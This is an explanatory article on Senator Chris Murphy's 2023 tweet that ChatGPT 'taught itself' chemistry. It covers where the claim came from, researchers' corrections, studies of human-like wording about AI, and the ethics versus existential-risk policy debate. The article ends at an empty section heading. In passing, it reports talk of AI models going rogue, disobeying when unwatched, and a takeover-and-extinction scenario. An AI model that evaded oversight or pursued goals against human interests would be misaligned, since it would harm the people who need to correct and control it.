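# Senator Chris Murphy's 2023 ChatGPT Warning and the Debate over How Policymakers Describe AI Risk

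## What did Senator Murphy say about ChatGPT, and where did the claim come from?

Chris Murphy, a Democrat, has represented Connecticut in the United States Senate since 2013. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who followed him on Twitter, recalled in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023) that he had seldom commented on artificial intelligence before the spring of 2023.

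On the night of Sunday, 26 March 2023, Murphy posted to his more than one million followers about ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released the previous November. He wrote that it had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry," that this "wasn't built into the model," and that nobody had programmed it in. "It decided to teach itself, then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked," he wrote. "Something is coming. We aren't ready." The post started an argument, first with AI researchers and then among commentators, about how public officials should describe AI and its dangers.

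Reports of the date differ by a day. The Daily Beast and VentureBeat wrote that Murphy sent the message on Sunday night, while Vice reported Monday, and the copy embedded in an article by Gizmodo (2023) is dated 27 March. Time zones probably explain the difference. When it was 8 p.m. in Washington on Sunday, it was midnight in Coordinated Universal Time, so anything Murphy posted after that was posted on Monday for much of the world.

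ChatGPT was then four months old. GPT-4, a successor that Fortune (2023) called far more capable, had come out on 14 March, and within days users were documenting how they had started companies with it. On Friday 24 March, the historian Yuval Noah Harari published an opinion piece in the New York Times with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology. They argued that AI threatened the "foundations of our society" if companies released it irresponsibly. The best available evidence suggests that Murphy's claim about chemistry came from Harris and Raskin.

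### How a language model picks up chemistry

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Transforming Chemistry With Transformers*, a set of lecture slides by the chemist Jablonka (2024), explains the process using material from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A model consists of a few hundred lines of code and an enormous file of numbers, called parameters. During training, the program predicts the next word in a stretch of text and compares its prediction with the word that follows. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. After enough rounds, a model given the words "cat sat on a" assigns "mat" a probability of 97 percent.

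The method is powerful because of its scale. According to Jablonka's slides, training Llama 2 70B, a model that Meta released later in 2023, took about ten terabytes of internet text and 6,000 processors running for twelve days, and cost roughly $2 million. The result was a 140-gigabyte file that can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. So developers train it a second time, on something like 100,000 ideal answers or comparisons between answers, which they hire people to produce.

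The model learns chemistry from its training text, which includes many books, journal articles and web pages on the subject, so nobody has to write the rules of chemistry into the program at either stage. A program that predicts such pages well must have captured some of the regularities in them. Jablonka illustrates the point with a much simpler program, which Tshitoyan and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2019. They trained it only on the abstracts of materials-science papers, and it placed words used in similar contexts close together. They then looked up the materials nearest to the word "thermoelectric," which means able to turn heat into electricity. Scientists had already reported many of these materials for this use, and physics calculations suggested that the many unreported ones tended to be better than average.

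So a program can, in an ordinary sense, end up with chemistry skills that no programmer put there. Researchers use a narrower term, "emergent ability", for a skill that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody set out to produce. The term does not imply that the program wanted the skill.

### "The A.I. Dilemma"

A single unnamed source "with close knowledge of the situation" told The Daily Beast that Murphy's tweet came from a presentation by Harris and Raskin. The outlet did not report whether Murphy had attended or watched a recording. Two other accounts are consistent with the source's claim. On the podcast Making Sense with Sam Harris in 2026, Tristan Harris recalled that he and Raskin had interviewed about a hundred people in AI in January 2023, turned the interviews into a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma," and taken it to New York, Washington and San Francisco. In the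 week of the tweet, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House on AI, complained to VentureBeat about a "show-and-tell in D.C. and San Francisco with deep fakes." He named no one, but the talk featured cloned voices and face-altering filters.

The wording is even better evidence. In the talk, which they gave before GPT-4 came out, Harris and Raskin spent several minutes on emergent abilities. They described a model that kept failing at arithmetic as developers made it bigger, with no other change, until at a certain size it began to get the sums right. Another model was trained on text in many languages but trained to answer questions only in English, and past a certain size it could also answer them in Persian. They quoted Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, as saying that there were few compelling explanations for such jumps.

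They called models of this kind "Gollems," after the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life, because the models had capacities nobody had "baked" into them. They immediately added, "Not saying that they're agentic," meaning that the models did not have minds or goals of their own. Early in the talk they had also set aside the "AGI apocalypse," in which an artificial general intelligence outstrips people, improves itself and grants somebody's careless wish at everyone else's expense. They thought that worry was real, but their subject was a handful of companies racing to release models before anyone knew what the models could do.

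The presenters gave chemistry as another example of emergence. They believed researchers had found out only "last week" that these models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry." They said ChatGPT did research chemistry better than many systems that scientists had trained for the purpose, and that anyone who wanted to make nerve gas from hardware store supplies could now ask it how. They added that "we just shipped that ability to over 100 million people."

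Much of Murphy's tweet closely paraphrases the presentation. "Taught itself" is the presenters' phrase, and "advanced chemistry" replaces their "research-grade chemistry." His line that the chemistry "wasn't built into the model" resembles their description of the golem, whose powers were not baked in. But they said the chemistry knowledge was "just in the model" and that people noticed it only after the product had shipped.

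Murphy described ChatGPT as acting by choice, which the presenters had not done. He wrote that it "decided" to teach itself. That word does not appear in the chemistry passage, and it conflicts with the presenters' remark about agency. He also wrote that ChatGPT "made its knowledge available," whereas the presenters had said that "we" shipped it, describing people who released a product without knowing what it could do.

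The talk made that mistake easy. Besides the golem, the presenters compared a chatbot to a "little alien" and to a nine-year-old who stops obeying once the trainer leaves the room. They also joked that an AI that had learned to fish would teach itself biology and chemistry and then catch all the fish in the sea. A listener might well remember these images but forget the one-sentence disclaimer.

Scholars of political communication would say the two versions frame the issue differently. Robert Entman gave the standard definition of framing in a 1993 article, "Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm." To frame an issue is to select some parts of it and make them stand out, in order to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. Harris and Raskin supplied all four. They defined the problem as the release into society of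 powerful models that nobody understood, and attributed it to a commercial race. They judged the companies irresponsible and called for slowing the rollout and bringing laws and institutions up to date. Murphy kept the problem but moved the cause from the companies to the machine. That left nobody to blame, and the only remedy was an implied call to get ready.

### The study behind the chemistry claim

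The presenters didn't name a paper when they described the discovery. The most likely candidate is *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?*, which Jablonka, Schwaller and colleagues posted as a preprint in February 2023. Coverage of the tweet doesn't confirm the connection, which rests on the paper's date and central finding. Like the presenters, the paper reported the surprising result that a general language model had matched or beaten tools chemists built for the job. Jablonka also cites two papers on language models that plan chemical work using outside software, but both date from April 2023, too late for the talk or the tweet.

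The researchers wanted a method for the small datasets that are common in chemistry, where specialists usually have to build their own knowledge into the software. In one test, they used a table of alloys that recorded whether each forms a single phase, with the metals evenly blended, or separates into several. They rewrote each row as a question and answer, such as "What is the phase of Co1Cu1Fe1Ni1V1?" and "multi-phase." They then fine-tuned GPT-3, a model OpenAI had introduced in 2020, by continuing its training on these pairs. Finally, they asked it about alloys that were not in the pairs.

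According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a 2026 review, GPT-3 was about as accurate as two purpose-built programs, Automatminer and CrabNet, and a model whose inputs other researchers had tuned by hand using about 1,000 examples, but it needed fewer examples. The researchers also tested it on compounds for which a Google search returned no exact match, to guard against answers the model might already have read. They then used it to predict other properties, including how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, what wavelength of light it absorbs, and how much product a reaction gives. A typical question, as paraphrased in *GPT-3 transforms chemical research* by NCCR MARVEL, the Swiss research center that publicized the work, was whether a chemical made with a given recipe would have a high yield. The researchers could also reverse the question and ask for a molecule with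 a desired property. GPT-3's advantage over conventional methods was clearest where data were scarce.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2024 as "Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry." In the University of Jena's *GPT-3 for Chemical Research*, co-author Berend Smit said the crucial point was that the tool was as easy to use as a literature search.

If this is the study the presenters had in mind, the finding had changed a good deal before it reached Murphy. The model was GPT-3, not ChatGPT. Four chemists had deliberately trained it on the tasks with chemical data, so it had not taught itself. Three of the four had already presented *Is GPT-3 all you need for machine learning for chemistry?* at a workshop in 2022, so the discovery was more than a week old. Predicting whether an alloy stays in one phase is also very different from telling a shopper how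 to make nerve gas. The presenters may have had other evidence for the nerve gas claim, but this study contains none.

The claim still has some basis. Jablonka and his colleagues called their result surprising, and it depended on what GPT-3 had learned from general text. Jablonka later showed that models of GPT-3's size or larger can make some chemical predictions without extra training, from a few worked examples in the question, and wrote that this "seems to be an 'emergent' property." But "research-grade" was too strong for the models of the time. As late as 2024, *Assessment of fine-tuned large language models for real-world chemistry and material science*, a follow-up with Jablonka and Smit among its authors, opened by stating that current language models had "limited chemical knowledge." When Jablonka's group tested the leading models on more than 7,000 chemistry questions, scores varied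 drastically by topic, and the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

### Critics of the talk, and the reaction to the tweet

"The A.I. Dilemma" had drawn criticism before Murphy repeated anything from it. More than a hundred people from media, government, philanthropy and business attended the New York session, according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023). One of them, the technology journalist Steven Levy, responded that March with a *WIRED* article called "How to Start an AI Panic." Levy agreed that companies should be thoughtful about how they roll out AI, but he wrote in a summary, quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, that it was "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse." His complaint about the tone is fair because Harris and Raskin opened with the Manhattan Project and the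 risk of human extinction, although they also expressly declined to talk about the apocalypse and praised the technology's benefits more than once.

Another journalist, Kara Swisher, challenged the evidence. The presenters had told their audience that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI, and had asked who would board a plane if half its engineers gave it those odds. In an interview after the talk, Swisher told Harris that the figure came from a single question in a survey that had not been peer reviewed and had around 150 responses. The Daily Beast added that the survey's organizers had contacted 4,271 experts. "Don't trust one survey," Harris replied. The New York Times piece of 24 March then repeated the figure and the airplane comparison. The chemistry line has a similar weakness, since it generalized about these models'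 abilities from what was probably one narrow study.

Venkatasubramanian went further than either journalist, telling VentureBeat that "an organized campaign of fear-mongering" was targeting policymakers, though he could not say who was behind it. He did not accuse Murphy of taking part and thought the senator was "genuinely concerned." A preprint, a tour of three cities and an opinion piece are enough to explain how the claim reached a senator, without any hidden campaign.

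Within hours, Mitchell and other researchers told Murphy that he had misdescribed how ChatGPT works, and Twitter users attached a corrective note to his tweet. He replied the same day that he had been using "shorthand" and that his premise was right.

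## Was his description wrong, and does human-like wording matter?

"Your description of ChatGPT is dangerously misinformed," Mitchell replied to Murphy. "Every sentence is incorrect." The reply got more likes than anything else she had posted on Twitter. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, she wrote that she wished she had been more polite, but she did not withdraw any of her criticism. She told The Daily Beast that ChatGPT "doesn't teach itself" and "doesn't decide anything."

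Grady Booch, a software engineer who helped develop the Unified Modeling Language, a standard way of diagramming software, told Murphy that his claim was "simply not true." Booch also criticized OpenAI for refusing to disclose what text it had used.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Gizmodo that the tweet contained several "fundamental errors." She called ChatGPT an "artefact" that people at OpenAI had designed, and said it answered the public's chemistry questions because OpenAI had "put that kind of interface on it." She also claimed more broadly that these systems mimic human communication but do not "actually understand the language much less reason," which someone could doubt while accepting her criticism of Murphy's wording.

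### The tweet, sentence by sentence

The last two sentences of Murphy's tweet, "Something is coming" and "We aren't ready," are a prediction and a judgment about society, so nobody can refute them by explaining how ChatGPT works. Mitchell's objections apply to the first four.

The word "decided" is false because the model never picks a subject to study. OpenAI's engineers start and stop the training, and in between, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters in the same way for a chemistry paper as for a recipe. It was also OpenAI, not ChatGPT, that made the model's knowledge "available to anyone who asked" by releasing the product.

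"Taught itself" is closer to the truth. Engineers call this kind of training "self-supervised" because the correct answer, the next word, is already in the text and nobody has to label it. But "taught itself" leaves out the company that chose the text, paid for the computers and ran the training, as well as the people who write and compare answers for the second round.

Murphy's word "advanced" was generous. Four days after the tweet, Josh Bloom (2023) put a dozen or so questions to the chatbot for *A Chemist Chats with ChatGPT. How Does it Do?* Bloom, who had spent more than twenty years in drug discovery, was mostly impressed. ChatGPT gave the correct boiling point of toluene and recognized that butyric acid and butanoic acid are the same compound. But when he asked how many isomers, or different arrangements of the same atoms, have the formula C4H14, it answered that there were two, butane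 and isobutane. Both are C4H10, and no C4H14 molecule exists, because four carbon atoms can hold at most ten hydrogens. Most of what ChatGPT got right was introductory course material.

Murphy was right that chemistry "wasn't built into the model" if he meant that no engineer had designed a chemistry feature. But most readers would probably have taken him to mean that the chemistry came from nowhere, which is wrong because the training data included a lot of writing about chemistry. Booch's complaint about OpenAI's secrecy matters here because outsiders could not check how much of that writing the data included.

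Murphy's statement that "Nobody programmed it to learn complicated chemistry" is true in the narrow sense that nobody wrote chemistry rules into the software, but OpenAI did program it to learn from whatever text it was given, including chemistry. The criticism that "every sentence is incorrect" therefore went too far, although the sentence containing "decided" deserved the ridicule, most of which was aimed at it.

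### The corrections had mistakes too

Twitter users attached a note to the tweet that described ChatGPT as "a system of averages" and ended, "It is not actual learning" (Birdwatch Archive, 2023). Averaging is a poor description of how a language model works, because the model's prediction depends on the words that come before, and an average of everything people have written would lose that context.

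The note's denial of "actual learning" is a dispute over what "learning" means. AI researchers say that a program learns when data make it better at a task, and by that standard ChatGPT learned during training. The note was meant to correct human-like language, but its writer also used it, writing that ChatGPT can "only understand how to generate text."

Another user proposed a note the same day, evidently about the same tweet, saying that ChatGPT "simply returns the information it was trained on." Bloom's impossible molecule is a good counterexample. It is very unlikely that any chemistry text gives C4H14 two isomers, so the program must have assembled that answer from patterns that usually work. Llama 2 70B, the Meta model mentioned earlier, is also roughly one-seventieth the size of the text it learned from, which is too small to hold all of that text word for word, though models do memorize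 some passages.

Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can't 'Decide' to Do Anything* rightly rejected "decided" but offered the wrong mechanism instead. It credited in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from the text a user has just typed, without any change to its parameters. For example, if someone types three molecules with their solubilities and then a fourth molecule, the model may continue the pattern with a plausible solubility. In-context learning can explain how ChatGPT adapts to an unfamiliar kind of question, but not how ChatGPT could give the boiling point of toluene, which Bloom did not supply. That information came from training.

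### When is shorthand harmless?

Murphy answered his critics in several tweets. He wrote that he knew AI doesn't "'learn' or 'teach itself' like a human," and that he was not talking about AI "going rogue and destroying humanity." He accused the critics of trying to "bully policymakers away from regulating new technology," which Mitchell found ironic, since she and many of the others wanted tech companies regulated. He insisted that handing so many human functions to AI could be disastrous, which may be true, but his original tweet hadn't mentioned it.

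Murphy's defense of shorthand is better than his critics allowed. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, points out in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that people talk this way about machines all the time. They complain that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed, or that a mail server "won't talk to the network." The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it were a rational agent. Shanahan considers it harmless because nobody takes it literally. He worries more about language models because they behave so much like people that listeners may start to take such descriptions literally.

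By that test, "learn" is usually safe among researchers, who know which procedure it stands for. Mitchell told The Daily Beast that training lets ChatGPT learn what human language looks like. Shanahan also accepts that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. But "decided" doesn't stand for anything that happens in training. Murphy's reply defended "learn" and "teach itself" but didn't mention "decided". He was also writing for the general public, and many of his readers couldn't tell which of his words not to take literally.

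Two months later, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggested another way to keep the everyday vocabulary, which was to think of a chatbot as playing a part. Some users claimed that spring that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had fallen in love with them. On this view, it had produced the lines of a character in love. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) endorses the idea and adds that fluent, human-like language is not enough evidence of consciousness, while leaving open whether artificial minds are possible. Role-play would not have justified Murphy's sentence, though, because he was describing how the model was made, not how it talks.

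### Does the wording change what people think?

Critics of anthropomorphism make three separate claims: human-like wording misstates how a system works, leads people to trust its output too much, and shifts responsibility from the makers to the machine. The word "decided" clearly misstates how a system works. The claims about trust and responsibility are predictions about readers, so testing them requires experiments.

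Bender and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 critique of language models, made both predictions in a statement the week of the tweet, responding to an open letter about AI rather than to Murphy. They wrote that anthropomorphic language lures people into "uncritically trusting" what ChatGPT produces, and that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

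Bender then helped test the prediction about trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented sixteen products, such as a drone and a legal adviser, and wrote two short pitches for each, one with human-like wording and one without. They showed 954 people pairs of products, one with each kind of pitch, and asked which product they would trust more for their own use or which would give its users better output. On the question about their own use, people chose the product with the human-like pitch 2,544 times (51 percent) and the other 2,441 times, which is close enough to an even split to be chance.

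One result that at first appeared to support the critics seems to have had more to do with the products than with the wording. When the researchers combined their two studies, products pitched with words for thinking, such as "know," "believe" and "decide," did slightly but significantly better. In the first study, people chose the human-like version about 56 percent of the time in this category. The preference vanished in the second study, when the researchers moved the thinking words from recommendation systems and personal assistants to different products.

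The plainer wording caused some confusion of its own. One participant preferred an email assistant "powered by automatic pattern matching" because they would trust it with their data "more than any AI," without realizing that it was AI. Still, the experiment differed considerably from Murphy's tweet. Participants made quick choices between imaginary products, and trusting an advertised product is different from believing an answer about chemistry. The tweet was also a warning, so it may have made some readers trust ChatGPT less.

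If the worry is that people will trust chatbots too much, how a chatbot is designed to behave seems to matter more than how a senator or anyone else describes it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people hold more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots that varied in friendliness, competence and empathy. Friendliness and signs of understanding the user's point of view predicted both how human the chatbot seemed and how much people trusted it.

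The evidence on responsibility is mixed. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) started from a portrait that sold at Christie's for $432,500 after its promoters had credited an algorithm with making it. The paper reports two studies, with almost 600 participants in all according to Technology Networks. In the second, people read a story about an AI-made artwork that described the AI either as a tool used by an artist or as an artist acting for itself, then divided up responsibility for the work. Those who read about an AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and less to the human artist, but they also gave more to the "technologist" who had created the learning algorithm.

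In a 2020 statement from MIT Sloan, Epstein warned that anthropomorphism could keep the public from holding individuals responsible. His own data were more mixed, since one of the humans was assigned more responsibility. In the study, the artist feeds data to the algorithm to produce a trained system, and the technologist wrote the algorithm. OpenAI did most of both jobs for ChatGPT, so the result doesn't predict whether a sentence like Murphy's would raise or lower the blame people assign to the company. The researchers acknowledged that the two stories also differed in what the AI did, not only in the words used for it. All the participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

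The experiment closest to the dispute over the tweet comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Between January and May 2026, the researchers gave people in the United States seven or eight pages of published writing about either language models or recommendation systems. They had edited each set into two versions with the same content. Where one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do," the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them." Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the analysis included the 815 who passed a reading test.

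The wording made little or no difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, so they could find evidence that the wording had no effect. When they combined the data for both technologies, they found such evidence on twelve of thirteen measures, including how much responsibility people gave developers and whether they feared losing control of AI. The result for developers' responsibility also held for language models alone. The language-model data were inconclusive on fear of losing control and on the AI's own responsibility.

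A fifth group, of 97 people, read openly alarming articles, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, but their views on developers' responsibility barely changed. The comparison is a little rough, because no matching group read something calmer and the questions about safety testing were different before and after. Even so, if Murphy's tweet changed any minds, "Something is coming. We aren't ready" probably had more effect than "decided."

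Hou and colleagues' findings don't necessarily contradict those of Epstein and colleagues. Epstein and colleagues told people about one artwork and asked who was responsible for it. Hou and colleagues changed the wording of general explanations and then asked about unrelated cases, such as a restaurant chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours. A human-like description may shift blame in the case it describes but have little effect on readers' general views. Neither experiment measured the effect of years of exposure, and Hou and colleagues point out that an effect too small for them to detect could still matter across a very large audience.

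### What later models can do

Bender's broader claim, that these systems do not reason, has held up much less well than her objections to Murphy's wording. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper described a language model as stitching words together according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning." That description reasonably explained ChatGPT's answer about C4H14. It also suggests that models would fail when a familiar method needs careful adaptation to a new problem.

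Chemistry exams are not the best way to check. ChemBench, a widely used set of 2,634 chemistry questions, is mostly multiple choice, and *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model can often find the answer by eliminating the wrong options. The paper reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o got 61 percent of the questions right and o1, a model built to reason through problems before answering, got 64 percent.

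*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test, made up of 50 unpublished physics research problems from specialists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Many of the specialists took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and write and run its own programs, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The researchers first marked several of these 49 answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

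One problem, about a black hole in four dimensions, shows the difference between copying and reasoning especially well. The closest published paper had worked out a similar case in five dimensions, so a solver had to find the paper, rework its equations for four, and write a program to solve them. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is the kind of error we would expect if they were only parrots. GPT-6 Astra made the change and got the right answer. It is no longer plausible that such systems only repeat or recombine text, though whether GPT-6 Astra understands the equations as a physicist does is a separate philosophical question.

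These results don't support Murphy's account of training. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the problems, many of which depend on detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized large parts of that literature. So Mitchell's point about chemistry also applies to physics: the knowledge came from text that people wrote and companies chose to train on. Scores measure what a trained model can do, so even a perfect score would not be evidence that the model chose what to learn.

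The word "decide" is easier to defend when it describes how an agent works on a problem someone has given it. GPT-6 Astra chose which papers to look up and which programs to write, and "decided to run a simulation" is reasonable shorthand for that. Shanahan did not rule out that such words might suit some future system. But people still set the problems, and in Chandra and colleagues' experience, current agents are poor at picking interesting ones or switching to a better question when the first proves too hard.

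## What was society supposed to be unprepared for?

In his first tweet, Murphy did not say what was coming. A few hours later he defended a more definite premise, that handing so many human functions to AI could be disastrous. He also complained, in the tweet that Gizmodo reprinted, that "we aren't having a functional conversation about this."

On this account, the danger is that an employer or a government agency lets software do a job that a person used to do, and many others follow, without anyone having talked through the consequences. This can end badly even if the software has no goals of its own.

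Murphy had also denied that he meant AI "going rogue," which puts him outside the AI-risk camp, the researchers and advocates who worry most about catastrophes that more capable future systems might cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes two main routes to catastrophe in that camp's writing. In one, people misuse AI or have accidents with it, for instance by making biological or chemical weapons. In the other, the rogue case, an AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests. Murphy may have had weapons in mind in his line about knowledge "available to anyone who asked," because Harris and Raskin had gone straight from chemistry to nerve gas, but the replies that Mitchell and Gizmodo quoted don't mention weapons.

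Critics still placed him in the AI-risk camp. When VentureBeat asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian about Murphy's follow-up, he said people should deal with harms already seen before they worry about "the potential takeover of the universe by generative AI." Murphy had not predicted a takeover, though his statement that a program "decided" to learn chemistry could easily make people think of one. His worry has stayed much the same since. Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, describes an essay in which Murphy warned of mass job loss and social upheaval.

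### Harms that were already here

The AI-ethics camp, which prioritizes the harms of systems already in use, thought Murphy was wrong to describe the problem as still to come. "Something is already here and we haven't been ready for it," Venkatasubramanian said. His example was that Black taxpayers faced audits at three times the rate of white taxpayers, which he called "an automated decision system problem." The problem had nothing to do with chatbots, and he thought the excitement over generative AI, which produces text and images, was keeping people from dealing with other software that was already doing damage.

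He also feared the use of ChatGPT on suicide hotlines. He had heard claims that one was going to use it, and said people would get hurt. He wanted strict guidance for any system doing that job. Lawmakers can write such a rule without first deciding how intelligent the software is.

Venkatasubramanian's examples, choosing whom to audit and talking to someone in crisis, are both human functions that an institution might hand to a machine, so they fit Murphy's stated premise rather well. The two men therefore disagreed less about the danger than the interview suggests. Venkatasubramanian also saw some good in the new alarm. He said that people like him had been "fearful and terrified for the last decade or so," and that the rest of the country was joining them because of ChatGPT.

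Others in the camp worried more about hype, corporate power and liability. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, told Murphy that countering the hype was "hard enough without politicians jumping in on the bandwagon." Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told Gizmodo that hype distracted people from the "deep dependency of this wave of AI on a small handful of firms." Without new policy, she said, those firms would decide where AI went, and the public could not hold them accountable. Bender asked who is accountable when ChatGPT puts "non-information" into the world. OpenAI "would like to say they aren't," she said, but she thought the government could say otherwise.

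For these critics, being unprepared meant lacking laws to deal with the companies and agencies already using AI. Venkatasubramanian had helped develop the federal government's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, but it was not legally binding. The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom* called it "little more than a glorified wish list." The article said Murphy was right about one thing, that "we aren't ready," but that he probably didn't realize he was also talking about himself.

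### "We are not ready"

Two much larger warnings appeared the same week. Mitchell heard about the first the day after her exchange with Murphy. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly.

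The letter covers Murphy's worry and goes well beyond it. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda and whether they should "automate away all the jobs," a question close to Murphy's premise. They also asked whether to develop minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us," and whether to risk losing control of civilization.

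The signatories wanted time to "give society a chance to adapt" and not "rush unprepared into a fall." During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would check that they were followed. Policymakers would set up new regulators, make companies liable for harm and require ways of telling real media from synthetic.

The other warning, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), is closer to Murphy's wording. Yudkowsky wrote both "We are not ready" and "We are not prepared" in the essay, which TIME published on 29 March. But Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, meant that researchers had not solved alignment, the problem of getting a very capable AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. He thought AI systems were improving far faster than anyone was learning to align them, and that building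 a superhumanly smart one would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted governments to shut down every large training run and to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

The disagreement matters for policy because people can correct only some mistakes. If businesses hand too many jobs to AI too quickly, even a late and clumsy response from legislatures can do some good. In Yudkowsky's scenario, nobody survives the first serious failure to learn from it. The better public conversation Murphy wanted might help prevent such a failure, but it would not be nearly enough.

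The Stochastic Parrots authors responded that Friday to the letter, which had cited their paper. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, and they objected to talk of imagined "powerful digital minds." According to the summary that introduces the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms are "real and present" and come from people and corporations, so regulators should instead concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell who had corrected Murphy), said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed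 campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have."

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan similarly complained that the letter proposed nothing against existing harms, such as careless misinformation, the unpaid use of artists' work and leaks of personal data, according to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023). This is unfair to the letter's requests for liability and watermarking, but it is a fair criticism of the pause itself, since six months without a bigger model would have left GPT-4 running as before.

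The ethics camp's demand for accountability has held up better than its dismissal of powerful AI as imaginary. After GPT-6 Astra's results on unpublished physics problems, it is hard to dismiss the signatories' worry as fantasy, even if one objects to the word "minds." Those results don't establish Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction, which depends on what such systems would do and whether anyone could stop them.

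Neither warning defended Murphy. He evidently had some supporters, because Mitchell wrote in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that her correction drew a huge number of replies, some fiercely hostile. Meredith Broussard, an associate professor at New York University, was the mildest of the experts Gizmodo quoted. She agreed that Murphy was wrong, but described him as "learning in public" and said there was "nothing wrong with being wrong as you learn things."

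### The case for waiting

Opponents of early regulation took the episode as a sign of panic. On 1 May 2023, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, published *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023), which quoted Murphy's tweet in full as evidence that confusion about AI had "spread among policymakers."

They argue that fear of a new technology follows a cycle, which they trace through novels, recorded music and film. Few people worry while the technology is rare. Then activists, threatened industries, journalists and politicians spread exaggerated fears, which subside as the public gets used to the technology, and the alarmists move on to something newer. In 1927, for instance, a physician at the University of Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. They thought generative AI was at the stage of rising panic,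 when politicians make fears respectable by repeating them, so they advised policymakers to hold off on any law aimed directly at generative AI until the cycle had ended.

Grady and Castro acknowledge some real concerns, such as deepfakes and intellectual property, and want any necessary laws to target actual harms. But they expect society and markets to adapt along the way, so being unprepared at the start doesn't trouble them much.

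One difficulty with their advice is that the technology is everywhere by the last stage of the cycle. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that "the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" a society introduces a technology, before investment and habit fix the early decisions in place. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes the passage to explain why early hearings on AI matter. If Winner is right, a legislature that waits for calm may have few choices left.

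The history is also less reassuring than Grady and Castro make it sound. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making records. Grady and Castro write that the union agreed to end the ban in return for royalties after a Senate committee hearing, and that fears deflated only "hereafter." People calmed down partly because of a negotiated settlement. All three of their main cases also come from the creative industries, and a history of asbestos or leaded gasoline would suggest a different cycle.

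Three and a half years later, the fear shows little sign of fading. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur et al., 2026) notes that surveys consistently find most people more concerned than optimistic about what AI will do to everyday life. The pause letter has 31,810 signatures, while a 2025 Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support has 134,015. These figures don't show that the fears are correct. Grady and Castro gave no timetable, but a lawmaker who took their advice in 2023 might well still be waiting for the fear to subside.

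### Was the ridicule meant to stop regulation?

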